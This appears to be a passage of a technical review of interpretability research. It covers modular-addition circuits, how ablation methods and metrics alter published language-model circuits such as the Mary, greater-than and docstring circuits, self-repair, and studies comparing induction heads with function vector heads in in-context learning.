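The new proof was tested on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from their explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the properties described in the two earlier accounts, so the failed proofs revealed differences that those accounts did not cover. But a failed proof does not show that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the coset account into a proof.

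### One algorithm beneath the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all follow the same abstract algorithm. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number in the range belongs to both cosets.

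A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so the paper introduces approximate ones. For a neuron with frequency 15, moving four numbers along turns its wave by only 1/59 of a circle, because 15 × 4 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59. The neuron therefore responds almost equally to 20, 24 and 28. For neurons with other frequencies, the numbers that produce similar responses are spaced differently. Only the right answer gets strong support at every frequency.

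The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Experiments with Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLP networks matched this for prime and composite moduli. The exception was a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which used every available frequency. Adding either another layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number to a few.

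In the main test, the researchers trained networks with one to four layers under many settings and replaced the inputs to the neurons with fitted waves. In most settings, the networks still answered every question correctly. In the first layer, one wave for a and one for b were enough, even in Clock transformers. This suggests that Clocks may rely less on attention to multiply than Zhong and colleagues assumed. Later layers of transformers also needed waves of a + b.

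These tests support shared features more strongly than a shared way of combining them. Clock and Pizza networks both start from waves, and the abstract plan, by design, does not specify how a network turns them into an answer. Evidence that networks favour exact cosets where these exist is mixed. They did for addition modulo 66, but 100,000 MLP networks trained modulo 91 showed no such preference. The proposed extension to permutations relies on the account by Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues had already found incomplete, and the paper reports no experiments on other groups.

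### Periodic features in 2026

The periodic features have been the most stable part of the finding. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged numbers in a circle. This differs from what neural collapse, a well-known theory of classifiers, predicts. Under that theory, a network adding modulo 59 should spread its 59 possible answers evenly over 58 dimensions, whereas each circle needs only two.

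How networks combine those features has varied with their attention, their width and whether they can shift the two inputs separately. A model trained for other purposes may do the task in yet another way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model has no separate mechanism for months or weekdays, and finds the month six months after August or the day five days after Wednesday by reusing its base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums.

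## 2023 to 2024: the same circuits under different ablations and metrics

For modular addition, researchers can test every possible input, and zero and mean ablation of a wave are the same operation. They have more choices to make when they study a circuit in a language model, including which text to sample, what to replace each removed output with and how to score the damage. In 2023 and 2024, several groups deliberately varied these choices on circuits that others had already published.

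Most of them tested the Mary circuit, the most studied circuit in a language model. Other test cases included induction, the greater-than circuit, the docstring circuit and compiled programs. Hanna and colleagues described the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a number above 73. Heimersheim and Janiak found the docstring circuit in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. If a Python function takes the arguments "file", "run" and "client", and its documentation already covers "file" and "run", the model should predict "client". The compiled programs, such as the one that tracks the share of "x", come from Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into transformer weights.

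### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of removing information from a prompt: adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and swapping those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". After each, they restored the original outputs of selected components and measured how far this recovered the right answer.

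The first test was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. Earlier researchers had used noise and concluded that recall depends mainly on MLP blocks in the early and middle layers. Restoring five neighbouring blocks at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped tokens. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on the number of blocks restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the effects were more concentrated with swapped tokens.

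Restoring blocks in groups also raised the peak. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, it was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as when they restored the blocks one at a time and added up the effects.

The metric changed the result too. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
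|---|---|---|
| Swapped tokens | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the ablation adds noise, the last subject token matters more than the middle ones if the effect is measured by probability, but less if it is measured by logit difference. The same experiment can therefore support opposite claims about where the model processes the subject.

Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely, and a complete circuit should include these. If the corruption has already reduced the right answer's probability to 3%, restoring such a component can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, which may be too little to notice. Logits have no lower bound, so Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over probability. They also recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise where possible, because noise may put the model into states that it never reaches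 on real text.

On the greater-than and docstring tasks, noise could make it very hard to tell which components mattered. On the Mary task, the two kinds of corruption picked out different sets of heads under every metric. Every combination of corruption and metric did find one of the circuit's two induction heads, but it also missed the other, so this is only weak evidence that induction heads are easier to find.

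### Replacing everything outside the circuit

Zhang and Nanda tested one head or one group of blocks at a time to find important components, while Miller and colleagues took complete circuits and replaced everything outside them. Miller and colleagues list six choices in such a test, including the replacement value, whether to ablate components or edges, and whether to treat each token position separately. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same choices.

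Heimersheim and Janiak specified the docstring circuit by its edges and token positions, but they tested it by resampling whole components at every position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. It scored low when they kept it only at the specified positions, which suggests that it also matters at other positions. The results also varied widely between prompts. Conmy and colleagues had already found that the docstring circuit found by their search also changes a lot when they ablate with zeros instead of resampled values.

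The replacement value strongly affects the score of a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays. There are three possible sports, so guessing is right about a third of the time, and mean ablation of the whole model gives roughly that accuracy. Resample ablation of the whole model gives 0%, because the replacement prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and so supplies a specific wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation but did much better under mean ablation. Modular addition has the same asymmetry, since resampling a wave inserts the answer to another sum. The 0% score does not refute the original finding, because the researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found every component.

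The Mary circuit, which originally scored 87%, scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100% when Miller and colleagues changed the method. Its score also depended on whether they averaged across prompts before or after computing percentages. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 on both, averaging first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%.

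One response is to look for the replacement value that does the least harm, as Li and Janson do. In their optimal ablation, the damage from removing a component c is

damage = (lowest average loss of M(x; c ← v) over all constants v) − (average loss of M(x))

Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. Resample ablation can't either, provided the replacement is drawn independently of x, because the average damage over many values is never less than the damage from the best single value. Optimal ablation therefore gives a lower bound on the damage from all three standard methods.

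The best constant isn't always zero or the mean. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 at random, and later components ignore the sign but fail if the value is 0. Zero and mean ablation both write 0, so the component looks essential. Optimal ablation can write +1 every time without hurting performance, which shows that the model uses no information from this component.

Li and Janson report that searches with optimal ablation found smaller circuits with lower loss than searches with earlier methods. One would expect this if some components had entered earlier circuits only because the replacement value disrupted the rest of the model. The result is evidence about the quality of the circuits, but it doesn't show that every method finds the same components. Optimal ablation also requires researchers to fit the replacement value to a set of inputs, so the results still depend on which inputs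 they choose.

### Strict tests of six circuits

These studies show that scores move, but not what score a good circuit should get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a given input. The researchers allowed the circuit to win on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
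- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, on the assumption that these were irrelevant, and measured the effect of removing an edge from them. A real edge should matter more than at least 90% of these.

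They applied the tests to two compiled programs and four circuits from trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: share of "x" so far | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Mary task | Fail | Fail | Fail |

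The compiled programs show that a circuit can pass all the tests when the correct circuit is known. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) also compiled four string operations, such as copying and reversing, and their search method recovered every neuron in the known circuits. But compiled programs are much tidier than trained networks, so they are better for checking a method than for predicting how well it will work on a language model.

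Induction did best among the trained circuits. Its failure on equivalence is consistent with Redwood's resampling tests, in which the simple account left out part of what the heads use. The equivalence test also depends on how often a circuit does better or worse than the model, not by how much. Even a circuit that did only slightly worse on every input would fail, while one that did far worse on half the inputs and slightly better on the other half could pass.

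The table does not reliably rank the circuits by robustness. For equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one. They tested each circuit in its original experimental setup and warn that circuits are not robust to changes in that setup. The induction and docstring circuits also come from smaller models than the greater-than and Mary circuits, which come from GPT-2 small. Induction may have done well partly because its model did less besides induction.

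Even the circuits that failed did better than random circuits in easier tests. The greater-than circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% the size of the model. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% the size of the model. These percentages are hard to compare, because a large random circuit may happen to contain the whole proposed circuit, and the chance of that differs between models. Taking this into account, Shi and colleagues judged the induction circuit closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit.

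Removing any one of the four trained circuits did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, and so could overlap with the proposed one, this was still true for induction and greater-than but not for docstring.

The published greater-than circuit also had many more edges than it needed. The researchers could remove about half of them without making the circuit less faithful to the model. This doesn't rule out that the circuit's main parts matter.

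The replacement method also affected the results on the greater-than task. With swapped tokens, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out only the circuit. With zeros, larger knockouts did more harm, as expected. The difference is probably because replacing every output with its value on another prompt produces the model's normal answer to that prompt, while replacing only the circuit's outputs mixes the two prompts, which can be worse than either. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with swapped tokens.

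### How backup components hide a head's importance

Some of the instability comes from the model's response to the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example that reduces to one formula. Let q be 1 while a main component works and 0 after its removal, and let b be the same for its backup:

output = q + (1 − q) · b

Removing either component alone leaves the output at 1, so testing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary. Methods that estimate importance from gradients would also miss the backup, because a small change in b has no effect while q is 1.

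The backup name movers in the Mary task were the first known case of self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested how common self-repair is by resampling individual attention heads in seven models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The paper used ordinary training text, so its results don't depend on one artificial task.

Their measure relies on a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the right token, ignoring anything later components do with it:

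self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model add back the other 0.3.

For each head, the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of all the models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied so much from token to token that no simple rule, such as "70% of the effect comes back", fitted the data. On some tokens the model overcorrected and predicted better without the head.

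### Repair without a backup

Not all of this repair comes from components that take over a job. Before a model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller. The new divisor S′ is then smaller too, which enlarges everything else in the stream. For a head with no later components to respond to it,

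change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component has changed what it does.

The size of this effect can depend on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had contributed positively to it. Other heads showed little difference between the methods. Two ablation methods can therefore give different results for a head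 simply because they change the size of the stream by different amounts.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

Another cause is erasure, in which a later neuron partly cancels what a head has written. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

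This affects component lists less than one might expect, because a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. A head that loses half its apparent effect will often still make the list. Rushing and Nanda expect most of the errors among borderline components, where differences in repair can determine which ones are included. On a narrow task, repair may also be complete, and then ablation can miss even a major component.

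They also mention that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be self-repaired, perhaps because these heads do the same basic job on every prompt. A lack of self-repair would help explain why single ablations have identified induction heads so consistently. But the remark is anecdotal, and later evidence complicates it.

### Finding backups under four kinds of ablation

Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding backups, which they call conditional co-ablation. It measures each candidate twice:

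1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and record how much the output changes.
2. Remove the main components, then remove the candidate as well, and record how much the output changes because of this second removal.
3. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second change is than the first.

In the formula above, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1, while an irrelevant component's effect stays at 0. Subtracting the first measurement also keeps components that were important all along from filling the top of the ranking.

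The Mary task provided a test because its backups were already known. Gong and colleagues removed the three main name movers and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small, eight of which were documented backups. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. They repeated the test with four replacement values, including random values with the same mean and spread as the head's normal output:

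| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resample | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The choice of replacement changed the single-ablation score by 0.15 but the conditional score by only 0.03, so allowing for backups removed most of the dependence on the ablation method. For the resampled and random values, the researchers drew one replacement per head and used it in both measurements, so that chance differences between draws could not be mistaken for a change in importance.

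As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. This gave a score of only 0.40, so it is unlikely that just any large disruption would expose the same heads. Fixing the layer normalisation at its original scale raised the main score from 0.94 to 0.98, so normalisation was hiding the backups, not creating them.

Despite the score of 0.94, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups. With eight backups among 141 heads, a method can rank the backups well on average and still put other heads near the top. The method also requires the main components to be identified beforehand, and the comparison of four ablations covers only one task in one model. The comparison shows that the method works well with each replacement value, but not that all four produce the same ranking.

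Gong and colleagues also tried the conditional method on induction in eight other models, starting from a few induction heads and using the method to choose more. In all eight, adding the chosen heads improved the circuit more than adding the same number of random heads. Adding each model's next strongest induction heads also helped, but the conditional method did better in five of the eight. Induction therefore seems to have some spare capacity, contrary to Rushing and Nanda's anecdotal remark. The two results can both be right, because the studies measured different things and induction heads may all contribute all the time, with none acting only as a backup.

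### When both results are correct

Miller and colleagues explain much of the disagreement differently, arguing that the ablation partly defines the task. In the greater-than example, swapping "1973" for "1901" removes the limit of 73 but keeps the information that the sentence needs a year. A circuit tested this way only has to include the components that make the model respect the limit. Under zero ablation, it also has to include the components that make the model produce a year. The two tests can therefore give different circuits that are both correct, just as the compiled program that counts "x" has one correct circuit under zero ablation and another under resampling.

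The reference set can narrow the task in the same way. When Mondorf and colleagues looked for circuits in a trained model that performs ten string operations, they computed the averages for mean ablation from examples of one operation at a time. Those examples all contained the same instruction, such as copy or reverse, so the averages could preserve it. Their circuits may therefore explain how the model reverses a string but not how it recognises the instruction to do so.

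Results can also differ because removing an effect is not the same as recreating it. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied how the counts of two symbols in a prompt change Pythia-410M's preference between two answers. They set selected heads to zero to measure how much of the effect disappeared, and separately gave those heads their average output from the opposite condition to measure how much of it came back. Zeroing might remove the effect just by disrupting the model. Recreating the effect is better evidence that the heads control it, but this can succeed even if other heads would have sustained the effect without them. In three of four symbol orderings, choosing heads for both removal and recovery, rather than by sensitivity alone, improved recovery by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect but reduced removal by 0.02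 to 0.05, so the best set of heads depended on which result the researchers wanted.

This reply does not apply to every disagreement. A change in layer normalisation, or noise that puts the model into an unnatural state, does not define a meaningful new task. Miller and colleagues also say that researchers should match the ablation to the claim, testing a circuit defined by its edges with edge ablations and one defined at certain positions with ablations at those positions. By that standard, the docstring circuit's low scores at its stated positions count against the original claim.

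However, the reply makes each finding narrower. If a circuit exists only relative to a set of replacement prompts, its name should include them, and two groups that study "the greater-than circuit" with different prompts may be studying different things. This has mostly not been a problem for induction, since the search by Conmy and colleagues found the same three heads whether it replaced activations with zeros or with resampled values.

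## 2024 to 2026: induction heads in large models and the dispute over what they are for

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too, but they ablated heads only in small models. Since 2024, several groups have ablated induction heads in models with up to 20 billion parameters. The groups identify these heads in nearly the same way but disagree about which abilities depend on them.

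### Removing the heads from Llama-3-8B

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova studied two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 attention heads). They measured few-shot accuracy, whereas Olsson and colleagues had measured loss.

The researchers chose heads by prefix-matching score alone, measured on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times. They did not require a high copying score, because heads that matter little for induction often copy well too. About 3% of Llama's heads scored 0.3 or more, and the best reached 0.98. The researchers removed the top 1% and then the top 3%, about 10 and 31 heads in Llama.

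The main tasks used made-up rules, so the models had to learn them from the prompt. In the Repetition task, each example was a string of four letters with a label. "P L P L" got the label "Foo" because a pair of letters repeated, and "D Y P A" got "Bar". After five or ten examples, the model had to label a new string. Other tasks used different letter patterns or pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Without examples, both models were right about half the time on the two-label tasks, no better than guessing.

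Literal induction is not enough for these tasks. The prompt ends with a colon, and a label followed every earlier colon, so a head that only matched colons would attend to "Foo" and "Bar" alike. To find the right label, a head has to favour earlier lines that resemble the new one. In the two-label word tasks, Crosbie and Shutova also prevented exact matches from helping. If the new pair was "mango shark", the prompt would not include "mango monkey".

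They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English sentences. Unlike the template averages Wang and colleagues used, this average does not preserve information about the task, such as the fact that the answer must be one of two labels.

For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, so that a difference between layers would not be mistaken for an effect of induction. On Repetition with ten examples, removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 85.9%. Removing the top 3% lowered it to 51.5%, close to guessing, compared with 79.7% for random heads.

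### Blocking the pattern but keeping the head

Removing a head also removes any other work it does, such as the "parroting" that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in one of their induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova therefore also used attention knockout, which stops a head from attending to particular positions. The researcher sets

score(i, j) = −∞

for each position j that the head must not read from position i. The exponential of −∞ is 0, so the attention weight becomes 0, and the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right label, 0.15 to the start of the text and 0.05 to everything else. If the researcher blocks the label, the other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

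Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention from each token to any token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category. A colon could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. In the word tasks, a fruit also could not attend to the words that followed earlier fruits.

When they did this in the top 1% of Llama's induction heads, accuracy on ten-shot Repetition fell to 65.3%. This was most of the drop that removing the heads had caused, so the heads contribute to this task mainly through the induction pattern.

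In InternLM2, knockout often did more harm than mean ablation. When applied to the top 3% of heads, knockout left accuracy on ten-shot Repetition at 61.2%, compared with 72.5% for mean ablation. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that these heads depend on the pattern to work properly. Another possible reason is spoofing, a term from Li and Janson. A head that cannot attend to its usual target still copies something from elsewhere, which may disrupt later layers more than an average output would.

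### Mean and zero ablation side by side

Crosbie and Shutova had started with zero ablation, and their appendix reports those results for the same heads and tasks. The table below gives accuracy in percent, with ten examples for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label ones:

| Task | Intact | Top 1%, mean | Top 1%, zero | Top 3%, mean | Top 3%, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | |
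| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| Word pairs 1, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Word pairs 2, two labels | 99.4 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| Word pairs 1, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| Word pairs 2, four labels | 81.3 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 46.5 |
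| **InternLM2-20B** | | | | | |
| Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| Recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 56.9 |
| Word pairs 1, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| Word pairs 2, two labels | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Word pairs 1, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 |
| Word pairs 2, four labels | 80.4 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 54.8 | 52.9 |

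The two methods differed by less than two points in 22 of the 24 comparisons at the 1% level, including the five-shot tests. At 3%, they differed by up to ten points. Neither method consistently did more damage. Mean ablation did more in 10 of 12 comparisons for Llama, while zero ablation did more in 9 of 12 for InternLM2.

The results for random heads changed more. When the researchers removed a random 3% of Llama's heads, accuracy on ten-shot Repetition was 79.7% with mean ablation and 91.2% with zero ablation. But the zero-ablation experiments drew random heads from any layer except the last, without matching the layers of the induction heads. Because both the ablation method and the way random heads were chosen changed, it is unclear which caused the difference. Even so, when 1% of heads were removed, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in 47 of 48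 comparisons across both methods.

### A percentage of a small number

The two models also did standard classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Here Crosbie and Shutova measured how much the examples helped:

benefit = (accuracy with ten examples) − (accuracy with none)

Removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama reduced the benefit of examples in the prompt by 63.8% on a task about recognising opinions, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On film reviews, removing the induction heads reduced the benefit by 113%, so the examples made the model slightly worse.

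The second figure, a fall of 113%, is measured against a small benefit. The intact model scored 92.4% without examples and 94.6% with them, a difference of 2.2 points, and the ablation changed that difference to −0.3. Zero ablation left a benefit of 0.8 points, a fall of 64%, although none of the underlying accuracies differed by more than 0.7 points between the two methods. Dividing by such a small benefit can make nearly identical results look very different.

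The result was clearer when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced "Positive" and "Negative", so that the model could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. Removing the top 1% of induction heads then reduced accuracy on film reviews from 94.0% to 70.7% with mean ablation and to 72.8% with zero ablation. Removing random heads reduced it by a percentage point or less.

These experiments show that the heads matter for such tasks, but not that they are the main mechanism, as Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge. Other heads could matter more.

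### Function vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested another candidate, function vector heads. Given "hot: cold, up: down, big:", a language model will usually answer "small". Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had earlier found that a model represents such a task in a compact form, now called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal activity can make it give opposites even when the prompt contains no examples. Function vector heads are the attention heads that supply this vector.

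To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt take three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

They then average the result over many tasks. A high score means the head's average output carries enough information about the task to help the model do it.

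The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% on both the function vector score and the induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of the model's heads, and a typical induction head ranked just as high on the function vector score.

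### Removing one kind of head while keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by mean ablation and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function vector heads hurt performance the most. Removing induction heads also hurt performance more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found.

However, as they removed more heads, the sets of induction heads and function vector heads increasingly overlapped. They therefore added a control called exclusion, in which they skipped the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

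In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects, so the 2022 results on small models may not apply to large ones.

The token-loss difference, the metric used for the 2022 results, gave the opposite ranking. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt consider this disagreement between metrics the main reason for the conflict with earlier work.

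The appendix repeats the few-shot experiment with zero ablation and with random ablation, which in this paper means replacing a head's output with that of another, randomly chosen head. Function vector heads still mattered more under both methods. Unlike ordinary resampling, random ablation can give later layers a signal they have never received from the ablated head. Neither this study nor the one by Crosbie and Shutova tried ordinary resampling.

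The conclusion therefore depended on the control and the metric. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation throughout their main experiments. They found that induction heads mattered for few-shot accuracy before they added the exclusion control but hardly mattered afterwards, at least in the larger models. When they switched to the token-loss difference, induction heads became the more important kind of head. Changing the replacement value did not change the main conclusion in either study.

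### What exclusion leaves open

Exclusion counts every head with a high function vector score as a function vector head, even if it also performs induction. An experiment that leaves such a head intact cannot show whether its induction was useful. The reverse exclusion partly answers this objection, because function vector heads without strong induction still mattered a great deal.

The two scores also differ in that the induction score measures where a head attends on random tokens, regardless of the effect on the answer, while the function vector score measures how much the head helps the model answer few-shot prompts. A drop in few-shot accuracy is therefore less surprising after removing heads with high function vector scores than after removing heads with high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this overlap between how heads were chosen and how they were tested by choosing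 heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on others, but all of these were few-shot tasks.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. "Foo" and "Bar" have no meaning outside the prompt, so a model has to take them from the examples. Many of the tasks in the later study, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, require an answer the model already knows, so copying should help more with the made-up labels. Testing this would require repeating the Foo and Bar experiments with function vector heads excluded.

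### Training a model with less reason to copy

Ablation can show what a finished model uses, but not whether induction heads helped it acquire the ability. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores had started with high induction scores, and none changed in the other direction. The researchers suggested that learning induction might help a model develop the more complex function vector mechanism.

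Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by changing what the model was trained to predict. Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss at any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. In "Marie Curie moved to Paris and Marie Curie", the second "Curie" is left out of the loss because "Marie Curie" has occurred before, but the second "Marie" is kept because "and Marie" is new. The model still reads every token but isn't trained to predict the ones that induction could supply. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

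The Hapax model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens ended up 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To test whether training on fewer predictions explained the drop, the researchers trained a control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated tokens correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the Hapax model 13.3%.

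Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that require something other than copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The two models scored about the same, 19.5% for the Hapax model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. But some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When they removed examples that shared the right answer, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. On three tasks with whole sentences, the ordinary model's average fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

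Copying can therefore contribute to few-shot accuracy, even on tasks that seem to require something else. A study that uses few-shot accuracy to compare induction heads with function vector heads may get different results depending on how often the answer is already in the prompt.

The token-loss difference tracked copying more closely. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as it had in 2022, but worsened over training in the Hapax model. When the researchers restricted it to tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the Hapax model did at least as well as the ordinary one. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's view that the token-loss difference is a poor measure of learning from examples.

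Function vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and mattered for its few-shot performance. Strong induction is therefore not necessary for them to form, at least in a model with 1 billion parameters. But Hapax weakened induction without eliminating it, so the remaining induction could still help these heads form. Both models also did poorly on these tasks in absolute terms, and the main results come from one training run for each model.

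### Training a model with more reason to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, giving models extra practice by inserting short passages into the training text. In one version, each passage was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed forward and reverse repeats. At the start of training, a passage came before about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero.

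At 130 million and 500 million parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than in models trained on ordinary text alone. Few-shot performance did not improve consistently. At 1 billion parameters, training on ordinary text alone produced the earlier and stronger induction heads and the best results on one of the two groups of few-shot tasks.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, without excluding function vector heads. As in Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, this did more damage than removing random heads, and the effect was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy on that group of tasks:

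| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | Added copying: induction heads | Added copying: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

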